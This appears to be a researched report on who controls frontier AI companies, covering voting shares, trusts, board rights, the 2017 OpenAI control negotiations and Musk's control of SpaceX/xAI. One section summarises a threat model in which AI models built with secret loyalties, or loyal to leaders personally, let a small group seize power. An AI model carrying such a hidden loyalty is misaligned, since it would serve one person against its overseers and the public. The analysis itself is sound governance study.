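# Who controls frontier AI companies: votes, trusts, golden shares and founder vetoes from the founding onward

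## What it means to control an AI company

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Only a few firms do this, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now a division of his rocket company SpaceX. Controlling such a company means having the power to choose its directors, replace its chief executive, dispose of its main assets and change its rules. These powers are called control rights. They are separate from economic rights, which are claims on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys it. At several AI companies, the people with the most of one kind of right have little of the other.

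### The assets

An AI company's central asset is a file containing its model's weights, the many numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The company also has the training code and data, contracts for computing capacity, and staff who know how to build the next model.

A corporation has more control over its weights and code than over its staff. In a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the economist Oliver Hart identified a firm with its nonhuman assets: machines, cash, client lists, patents, copyrights and rights under contracts. He left people out because nobody can buy or sell them. On that view, the weights and code belong fully to the company, and whoever directs it can have them copied, sold, published or deleted, but can't stop the staff from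 leaving.

Controlling an AI company gives only partial control over its computing, since AI companies rent much of it. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, citing SpaceX's prospectus. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Whoever controls Anthropic can therefore exercise its rights under the contract, but those are worth less than owning the chips.

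### From shareholders to staff

Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do. Other states have an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a free law textbook.

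Shareholders cannot order the company to withhold a dangerous model, but they can elect directors who will withhold it or remove directors who won't. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. At a public benefit corporation, the for-profit form that Anthropic and OpenAI both use, they must also weigh a stated public purpose.

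Four kinds of document set the rules for who controls an AI company. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates the classes of shares and fixes their votes. The bylaws cover more routine matters, such as how the board appoints officers, and the charter overrides them where the two conflict. Investor agreements are contracts in which the company or its founders promise particular investors a board seat, a veto or access to information. If a trust holds some of the shares, a trust agreement sets out who the trustees are and how they must use their votes.

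Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state, which is how the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman got Anthropic's (Willison, 2026). A private company's investor agreements, however, are usually confidential.

Delaware law also allows the charter to override the default by giving some of the board's powers to someone else, letting one class of shares elect particular directors, or giving some directors more votes than others. When a class elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Most of the unusual arrangements at AI companies rely on these permissions.

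### Votes without money, and money without votes

Suppose a company called Larkspur AI has 100 shares. An investor who paid for most of the computing holds 60 nonvoting shares, the founder holds 25 voting shares, and the employees hold the other 15 voting shares. The founder has 25 of the 40 votes, or 62.5%, and so elects the whole board, even though the investor is the largest owner, with 60% of the economic rights.

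Now suppose Larkspur's charter creates one more share and gives it to a trust. The share carries no claim on profits, and its only power is to elect three of the five directors.

| Holder | Claim on profits | Votes on general matters | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| Founder | 25% | 62.5% | 2 |
| Employees | 15% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Trust | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The trust has no money in the company but now chooses most of its board. The founder still wins any general shareholder vote, but mergers and the sale of the whole business also need approval from the board, which the founder no longer controls.

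Larkspur resembles a real company, Anthropic, but is simpler. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes one class of stock through which a trust elects a majority of the directors, and another that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Neither class has any economic rights. A third class has full economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them, and its holders are mainly business partners. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among them.

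Separating voting power from financial ownership is no longer rare, though Anthropic's way of doing it is unusual. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### What contracts leave out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 article by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, gives the standard explanation of why anyone would want control rather than rely on a good contract to secure the money or the safety promises they care about. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains it with the example of a coal mine.

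Grossman and Hart define ownership as the residual control right, which is the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. For example, a power plant might set up next to a coal mine and sign a long contract that doesn't mention the coal's ash content. Ten years later, ash matters because high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine can supply high-ash coal or charge a great deal to switch, and the plant has no other supplier. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, its owner could order low-ash coal and fire a manager who refused.

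This problem is severe for AI companies. Someone drafting an agreement with an AI developer in 2021 could not have listed the capabilities that would worry people in 2026, or said what testing each would need. Even recent documents have gaps. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Under the Delaware default, a decision that no document assigns falls to the board and the executives it delegates to, so whoever has the right to choose the board also has power over questions that nobody has thought of yet.

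Hart applies the same reasoning to investors. A manager who has taken an investor's money may overpay herself, pursue a strategy the investor dislikes, or stay in the job when someone else would do it better. No contract covers all of that, so investors ask for votes. One reason Hart gives for the manager to refuse is the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company, which an investor with full control might abandon for profit.

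The theory also implies that legal control has limits. Hart notes that if the mine's manager is indispensable, buying the mine achieves little, because she can still demand a high price. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

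### Why founding terms last

For a short time a company's rules are easy to change. Until it has received payment for any of its stock, a majority of its directors can rewrite the charter by themselves, under the Delaware Code. (If there are no directors yet, the incorporators who filed the papers can do it.)

After that, an amendment generally needs a board resolution and then a majority of the outstanding voting stock. If it would worsen the powers or special rights of one class of shares, it also needs a majority of that class voting separately, even if those shares otherwise carry no vote. So Larkspur's trust can block an amendment that would take away its right to elect directors, although it owns one share in 101, and the investor can block an amendment that would cut the special rights of its non-voting stock. A charter can also set a higher threshold for some decision, such as 75%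 of the votes, and removing that threshold then takes at least 75% too.

The people who benefit from a founding term must therefore usually agree to give it up. They sometimes agree, most obviously when the company needs money and a new investor makes the change a condition. Terms that give no class of shares a special right are less protected. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but Willison found that the later versions use different wording. The wording in the 2026 prospectus is "the long-term benefit of humanity".

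### Capture, and four questions that test for it

In this report, one person or investor has captured a company if they can exercise its control rights without the consent of anyone independent of them. Before Larkspur had a trust, its founder had captured the company while holding a quarter of the economic rights.

The simplest way to control a company is to hold most of the votes. Delaware's definition of a "controlling stockholder", which triggers special rules on self-dealing, includes two other ways. One is having the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board. The other is holding at least a third of the votes and having managerial authority, if the combination gives the holder as much power as a majority of the votes would. A third of the votes can work like a majority because many shareholders never vote. Someone with 34% wins whenever no more than half of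 the remaining 66% is voted, even if all of those votes are opposed.

Four questions show whether a company is open to capture:

1. *Who can choose most of the directors?* By default, whoever has most of the votes. The charter may give seats to a particular class, and since it may also give some directors extra votes, counting seats is not always enough.
2. *Who can replace the chief executive?* Normally a majority of the board.
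3. *Who can sell or license the core assets?* Under the Delaware Code, selling all or substantially all of the assets takes both the board and a majority of the voting stock. Courts decide what counts as "substantially all", and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) describes their test as whether the assets are vital to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and affects its existence and purpose. An everyday license to use a model would be very unlikely to qualify, so management can grant one alone. The board can also pledge the assets for a loan without asking shareholders, unless the charter provides otherwise, and a lender who later seizes them needs no shareholder vote either.
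4. *Who can change these rules?* The board, a majority of the votes, and any class whose rights would suffer.

In a company with one class of shares and one person holding 51% of them, that person is the answer to all four questions. At Larkspur with its trust, the answer to the first two is the trust, and the last two require the trust's directors and the founder to agree.

Under Delaware law, a director can count as independent even if an interested party nominated or voted for them. That standard is reasonable when a court is reviewing a single deal, but it is too lenient as a test for capture. A director whom the founder can remove at any time is a weak check on the founder, however honest the director is. A trust whose trustees the founder picks is also a weak check.

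### Effects beyond the company

In most industries, the capture of a company mainly harms its other shareholders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make it harm everyone. Anyone seizing power has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and their refusal has been a real protection. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might be able to seize power without them.

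They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution. Someone inside a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, and later models might inherit it if AI helps to train them. Or a few people could keep for themselves the strongest capabilities in areas such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategy. The head of an AI company is well placed to do all three because they have access to unreleased models and authority over the people who train them.

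The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace that cooperation, and on nobody else having comparable systems at the time. It is also only partly about corporate control, because an engineer could plant a secret loyalty without owning any shares, and an independent board that meets every few weeks might never learn of it. Independent control rights do give somebody the authority to demand audits, require more than one person to approve access to the weights, and dismiss a chief executive who refuses.

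Dividing control also has drawbacks. Hart's mine manager stops looking for better methods once an owner with a veto can take a cut of the gains. Later work by Hart and John Moore, which VoxEU summarizes, found that highly complementary assets should have a single owner. Model weights, training code and computing plausibly fit that description. Divided owners can also deadlock. When two parties each own half of a joint venture and cannot agree on whether to wind it up, Delaware law allows either to petition a court, which may dissolve the company. If several bodies share responsibility for releasing a model, each can blame another when the release goes wrong.

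These objections are serious, but the economic theory behind the first two counts only gains and losses to the bargaining parties. It leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the whole concern of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Deadlock is a particular worry because it favors the chief executive, who goes on running the company while the board argues.

Control can also be divided by type of decision, so that not everything needs everyone's consent. Hart cites Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg's study of venture capital contracts. Many of these contracts leave the entrepreneur in charge while the company does well and give the investor control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An AI company could similarly leave product decisions to its chief executive and require independent consent only for a few decisions, such as selling the weights or changing who elects the board.

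## OpenAI's 2017 negotiations over majority control

In the late summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders negotiated over who would control a for-profit company they planned to build around their research, but they never agreed. The negotiations are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI in 2024. The suit made public emails, texts and private notes from the time, and most of the people involved testified in 2026. A jury rejected Musk's claims that May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

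Four founders of OpenAI, then only a nonprofit, took part in the negotiations. Musk and Sam Altman were its co-chairs. Greg Brockman is now its president, and Ilya Sutskever later became its chief scientist. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, carried messages between him and the others.

### The need for money

OpenAI had about 55 staff and relied on donations. Musk was its biggest backer, giving $5 million a quarter. He gave about $38 million in total, including office rent that he paid until 2020, according to the judge's pretrial order in *Musk v. Altman*.

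On July 12, 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that hardware determined the pace of AI research, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost at most $12 million up front and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, which a charity backed by Musk could just about afford. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year after that, and he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, would require somewhat under $10 billion of hardware.

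The next day Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more, according to a text Brockman sent that night. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On August 11 an OpenAI system beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI."

In court, Musk stressed that he had wanted OpenAI to remain a "philanthropic endeavor", a phrase from notes of a September 2017 call. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes a longer extract, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is essentially philanthropic and is also a "B-corp or C-corp", both for-profit forms. He adds that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. So in 2017 Musk supported a for-profit with a charitable purpose, and the quarrel was about who would control it.

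### Equal shares or a majority

Brockman testified that in August the other founders proposed equal shares for all four. Musk said "I decline", stormed around the table and grabbed a painting of a Tesla, as The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI* recounts. Brockman told the jury, "I actually thought he was going to hit me," according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

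An email from August 28 supports the part about equal shares. In it, Zilis told Musk that Brockman was "still instinctually anchored on equal split" and that she disagreed with him. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a transcript of the court exhibits.

Musk wanted a majority. A September 4 text message between Zilis and Brockman called him "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50% to 60%. (OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, and the transcript attributes it to Brockman.) A share table from that September reportedly gave him 51.2%, near the bottom of the range. Altman testified that an early number from Musk was 90%, though he was recalling it almost nine years later (Arab News, *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*). The testimony about equal shares is compatible with the reported table because the others offered equal shares and Musk held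 out for a majority.

Musk told the jury he wanted a majority because he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction" and because he was providing most of the capital, according to Techyes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. OpenAI's account adds that he said he had been burned by lacking control before, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

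Musk needed economic rights to get money for Mars and control rights to set the company's direction, but he could have had one without a majority of the other. Zilis partly noticed this on September 4, when she asked, "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" She understood the proposal to give all power to the board, where Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was larger.

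According to Zilis's August 28 account, Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having near-full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, provided they could overrule him in extreme cases where everyone else disagreed. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would spread out after the first two or three years. This amounted to a sunset clause, a term that ends a special right on a set date or event. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

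### The board and the new company

The talks resumed anyway, and on September 13 Musk emailed Sutskever a plan for the board. Investors in the first round would receive preferred stock, separate from the founders' and employees' common stock, and could appoint four directors. Musk would hold most of the preferred stock. Common shareholders would elect three more directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

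Control would change because the board would grow to 12 members or, more likely, 16. New lead investors would probably get seats, and some independent directors would join. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove one of these directors.

| Board size | Musk's appointees | Elected by common stock | Later additions | Musk's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
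| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Press reports of Musk's testimony give different board sizes, but both match the email at different stages of the board's growth. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* describes him as seeking four of seven seats, while Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as appointing four of 12.

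Musk also wanted to be chief executive, according to Brockman. At trial Musk recalled discussing himself and Altman as co-chairs, but said he did not recall a discussion of who would be chief executive.

ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture on September 15. OpenAI gives its name as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. With over half the shares, four of seven directors and the top job, Musk would have been the answer to all four questions about capture on the company's first day. The only right he clearly would not have controlled was the common shareholders' right to elect their three directors.

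### "Honest Thoughts"

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" from himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment but had realized it was a mistake. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. As an example, they noted that he had said he hated being a chief executive, yet needed the title so everyone would know who was in charge.

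Musk had apparently argued that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. This is Oliver Hart's point about the indispensable manager. They answered that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. Their ability to leave would therefore give them the most power at the start, when they least needed it.

They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments during the talks, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they could not tell how AGI connected to his "political goals". In the same email, they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they were ready to ignore it. Musk testified that Altman first supported giving him majority control and then, as Musk understood it, talked the other two out of it.

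Brockman and Sutskever had mixed motives, which they partly admitted. They told Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control. In his private notes that September, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and wrote that Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk told the jury that the two had gone back on their agreement and really wanted as much of the company as possible. The notes partly support this, but worries about money don't explain why they had demanded a time limit on control three weeks before the email.

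Musk replied nine minutes after the email that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. "Discussions are over," he wrote. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Privately, he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

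### From refusal to departure

Musk next sought more control of the nonprofit itself, according to *The truth Elon left out*. In early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise from them not to quit for some period, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. They considered these terms but never agreed to them.

Brockman wrote in his notes on November 6 that he and Sutskever still preferred a for-profit. He wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without him. The judge's order sets these lines beside the assurances Musk was getting about the nonprofit. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a for-profit, and it points to other lines in the notes showing that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to try raising money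 as a nonprofit first.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on a "path of certain failure relative to Google". On February 1 he forwarded a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". The proposal came from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla. The others did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in the September email to making an acquisition through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on February 20. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

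### Would Musk's control have been temporary?

Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly when new investors came in, as it had at Tesla, where he now owns about 15%. Selling new shares dilutes existing holders, reducing the percentage each one owns. If someone owns a fraction *s* of a company and new shares sold to others make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, the holder is left with *s* × (1 − *f*).

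Suppose the company has 100 shares and Musk holds 51.2. It needs to sell only 2.4 more for him to fall to exactly half, since 51.2 is half of 102.4. Those new shares are about 2.3% of the enlarged company. If it sells enough that new shares make up 20% of the total, he drops to about 41%. A larger opening stake lasts longer:

| Opening stake | New shares needed to bring it to half | After one 20% issue | After two | After three |
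|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 2.3% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 26.2% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 48.0% | 38.4% | 30.7% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 72.0% | 57.6% | 46.1% |

Zilis's August email had suggested raising $200 million to $1 billion at the start, and the founders expected to need billions later. A company raising that much from outsiders would almost certainly have sold more than 2.3% of itself. Musk's claim therefore holds up well for a 51.2% stake, as far as the shares are concerned.

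It depends, though, on somebody else buying the new shares, and Musk was the main source of money. Investors often negotiate a pre-emptive right, which lets them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. With that right, Musk could have stayed at 51.2% indefinitely, at a cost of $512 million in a $1 billion round. Another common anti-dilution term gives an investor extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than the investor paid, but it would not have preserved his majority while the price was rising. Musk asked for neither in his September 13 email, but a board he controlled would have decided when to issue shares, to whom, and whether they carried votes.

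Musk might still have kept control after losing his majority. With 41% of the votes, he would win whenever less than about 69% of the other shares voted against him, though that helps little in a startup where a few large investors all vote. His example of Tesla is not very reassuring, since he is still its chief executive.

The board seats would have lasted longest, because the right to appoint four directors belonged to a class of stock, whatever percentage of the company that class came to represent. Adding an eighth director to the board of seven would have ended Musk's majority, but it would have required six votes, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked it. Any two of the other founders could likewise have stopped him from adding directors of his own. Removing the class's right to appoint directors would also have required the consent of the class, most of which Musk would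 have held.

This may be reading too much into an email in which Musk described himself as "super tired", and he may well have meant to give up control. Lawyers might have drafted something different, and new investors could have demanded a board seat in return for their money, as Musk expected. He also wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

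Musk does not seem to have been willing to bind himself to giving up control later. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days and would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit when he testified, but Zilis's August email confirms that the others had asked for a guarantee, and Musk's plan two weeks later had no end date. Altman also recalled that when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe he should pass it to his children. Without a term ending his special rights at death or on a fixed date, his heirs could have inherited the stock and the four board seats without having promised to give them up.

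## Control by a single founder through extra votes

Elon Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI relied on his owning just over half of the shares. Almost any sale of new stock would have ended that majority. Founders can avoid this problem with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. A company with both kinds has a dual-class structure. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, and Musk controls SpaceX, the owner of xAI, through a version with several extra protections.

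### How small a stake is enough

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, with *k* votes each. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *s*, with one vote each. The founder has a majority when *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which rearranges to:

*s* > 1/(*k* + 1)

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, as at Meta and SpaceX, needs just over 1/11 of the company, or 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes if all other shares carry one. Renaissance Capital, which researches initial public offerings (IPOs), lists recent examples of companies with 15 and 30 votes per share.

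| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Any company with one class of shares |
| 10 | 9.1% | Meta, SpaceX |
| 15 | 6.3% | BitGo, a cryptocurrency company |
| 30 | 3.2% | Navan, an expense software company |
| 100 | 1.0% | Thinking Machines Lab, according to press reports |

Extra votes also make control much harder to dilute. If Musk's proposed 51.2% stake in the OpenAI company had carried ten votes per share, he would have kept a majority of the votes until new ordinary shares made up 82% of the enlarged company. With one vote per share, he would have lost it once new shares reached 2.3%.

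The formula applies when the founder holds all the supervoting shares and every other share has a vote. If other people hold some of the supervoting shares, the founder needs a larger stake. If the company issues nonvoting shares, the founder can keep control with a smaller stake, with no lower limit, because nonvoting shares dilute the founder's claim on profits without reducing the founder's share of the votes.

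### Meta

In April 2026, Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, which carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares. That gave him about 13.5% of all the shares and 60.8% of the votes.

He could sell about 111 million shares, a third of his holding, and still have a majority of the votes, assuming the shares he sold became ordinary ones, as they usually do in dual-class companies.

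In May 2026, Meta shareholders voted on a proposal to end this arrangement. It asked the board to move to one vote per share and recommended phasing out the extra votes over seven years or another period the board could justify, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page run by PRI, a network of responsible investors. The proposal got 26% of the votes cast for or against, based on the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

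Meta doesn't split its results by class, but it is easy to estimate the split because Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Class B. If every Class B share at the meeting opposed the proposal, then ordinary shareholders cast about 85% of their votes in favor of it. Even a unanimous vote by them would have failed. (Another proposal at the same meeting asked Meta to publish results by class. That failed too.)

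A founder's extra votes can also decide who becomes a director. Ordinary shareholders appear to have withheld about 56% of their votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, but he still won with 83% of the total.

Meta describes 11 of its 12 directors as independent. They could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them. So they can question him, delay him, and perhaps embarrass him by resigning, but they can't overrule him for long on anything he cares about, including what Meta does with its AI models.

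### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The AI news site The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outsider to assess its progress each year and xAI to publish a report on it.

xAI kept its public benefit status for about a year. It gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time. A stated purpose is a weak safeguard for a company's mission when the person it is supposed to restrain controls the votes, because he can have it removed.

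Two mergers then moved xAI's assets. xAI acquired X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its IPO prospectus, restates the company's past accounts to include both businesses because the deals were "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The third question about capture is who can sell the core assets, and for xAI's models the answer was Musk.

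#### Votes and board seats

SpaceX has the same ten-to-one ratio as Meta. The draft put Musk's share of the votes after the IPO at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares.

He holds about 46% of the shares, including 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that vest only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote the unvested shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company. Without them, he would still have a large majority of the votes.

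Musk's control comes partly from the ten votes that each Class B share carries. Class B shareholders, voting on their own, can also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, which is five on a board of eight. Musk can elect the other three too as long as he has most of the total votes.

This right would let him stay in charge long after he lost his majority of the total votes. If he sold shares while the other Class B holders kept theirs, he would lose that majority when he owned about 12% of the company. The threshold is above 9.1% because those other holders also have ten votes per share. He could own less than 4% of the company and still have most of the Class B stock, which would let him choose most of the board. The right to elect those directors ends only when no Class B shares are left.

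Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI gave his class of stock four board seats, a fixed number that would have been outnumbered as the board grew. At SpaceX, the number of Class B seats grows with the board.

#### Removing Musk

A board can normally replace the chief executive. At SpaceX, the charter also requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of pension funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

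This protects Musk more than Meta's arrangement protects Zuckerberg. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and face the consequences afterward, but Musk's directors can't dismiss him without his consent, even if they all agree that he should go.

#### No end date

Musk's extra votes have no expiry date. A Class B share turns into an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it or pledges it to a lender, so a buyer or creditor can't acquire the extra votes. But the draft lists many exceptions, including transfers to family members, to certain trusts and for some kinds of estate planning, so Musk could probably leave his control to his heirs. Altman testified that Musk raised the same possibility for OpenAI in 2017.

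SpaceX can also create 10 billion nonvoting Class C shares. None existed at the IPO, but the company could use them to raise money or buy other businesses without reducing Musk's share of the votes. It may issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain related entities.

Because Musk has more than half the votes, SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. It therefore doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Its charter also allows Musk to run businesses that compete with it.

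That last term matters for AI because Musk also runs Tesla, which is working with SpaceX on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab. When SpaceX filed the draft, the two companies had not agreed on financial terms or intellectual property rights. A license could transfer much of the technology's value without a sale that shareholders would vote on. SpaceX warned investors that Musk's interests might conflict with theirs.

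### Extra votes in the boardroom

Supervoting shares give a founder power over who sits on the board. A charter can also give a founder extra votes as a director.

The best-known case is Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In spring 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a $2 billion investment in the company. The Information reported that Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one (cited in Garfinkle, 2025, *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*).

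With four other directors, Murati would have five votes out of nine. If investors then added two more directors, she would have seven out of 13. Investors can never outvote her by appointing more directors, because each new director also gives her another vote.

Her extra votes on the board wouldn't be enough to secure her control, because shareholders with a majority of votes could remove her as a director, and she would then lose them. The reported deal would protect her from this by giving the founding team's shares 100 votes each. At 100 votes per share, the team would need only about 1% of the company to outvote everyone else, as long as its members voted together.

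The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about whether this was sensible. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it a "governance innovation" because investors tend to collect board seats with each round of funding until they outnumber everyone else, and this term prevents that. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought investors might accept it for a chance of owning part of the next Google. If the company failed, a larger one would probably buy it for its staff, and the investors could get their money back first through a standard term called a liquidation preference. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of having a board, since the other directors no longer have any real role in decisions such as when to sell the company.

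Okike's objection is the important one for capture. Butler's reasoning explains why investors would agree to such terms, but it covers only their money, and nobody in that negotiation represents people outside the company.

It is unclear whether these terms still hold. The reports came out before the deal closed, the company declined to comment, and Andreessen Horowitz didn't respond. Garfinkle notes that investors in later rounds may insist on more conventional terms if a company performs poorly.

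According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, Murati fired Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer at Thinking Machines, in January 2026, and two other researchers quit by Slack message while she was still telling the staff about the firing. The article suggested that a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation might be at risk. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that all three, members of the founding team, were returning to OpenAI.

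A chief executive can usually fire a chief technology officer without special powers, so their departure reveals little about Murati's vote. If the departing founders kept their 100-vote shares with the votes intact, people working for a competitor may now have a say in who runs the company. Under many agreements, the company takes back unvested shares when someone leaves, but the terms here aren't public. The episode supports Oliver Hart's point about indispensable people, because Murati could win every board vote and still be unable to make anyone stay.

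### Founder-led labs with less disclosure

Much less is known about several other founder-led companies. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so Liang didn't have to bargain over votes with outside investors at the start.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a dual-class structure. The Hong Kong exchange's rules at the time were stricter than the limits in SpaceX's charter. They allowed at most ten votes per share and ended the extra votes if the holder died or left the board. They also required one vote per share for some decisions, including changes to the company's constitution and the choice of independent directors, so a founder could control most decisions but would find it harder to rewrite the company's rules alone.

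No comparable public account exists of the founders' votes at the French company Mistral or at Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence's charter would be of interest because Sutskever objected to Musk's terms in 2017.

### How dual-class companies perform

Dual-class shares used to be rare. None of the 22 technology companies that went public in the US in 1980 had them, compared with 15 of 31 in 2025 (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*).

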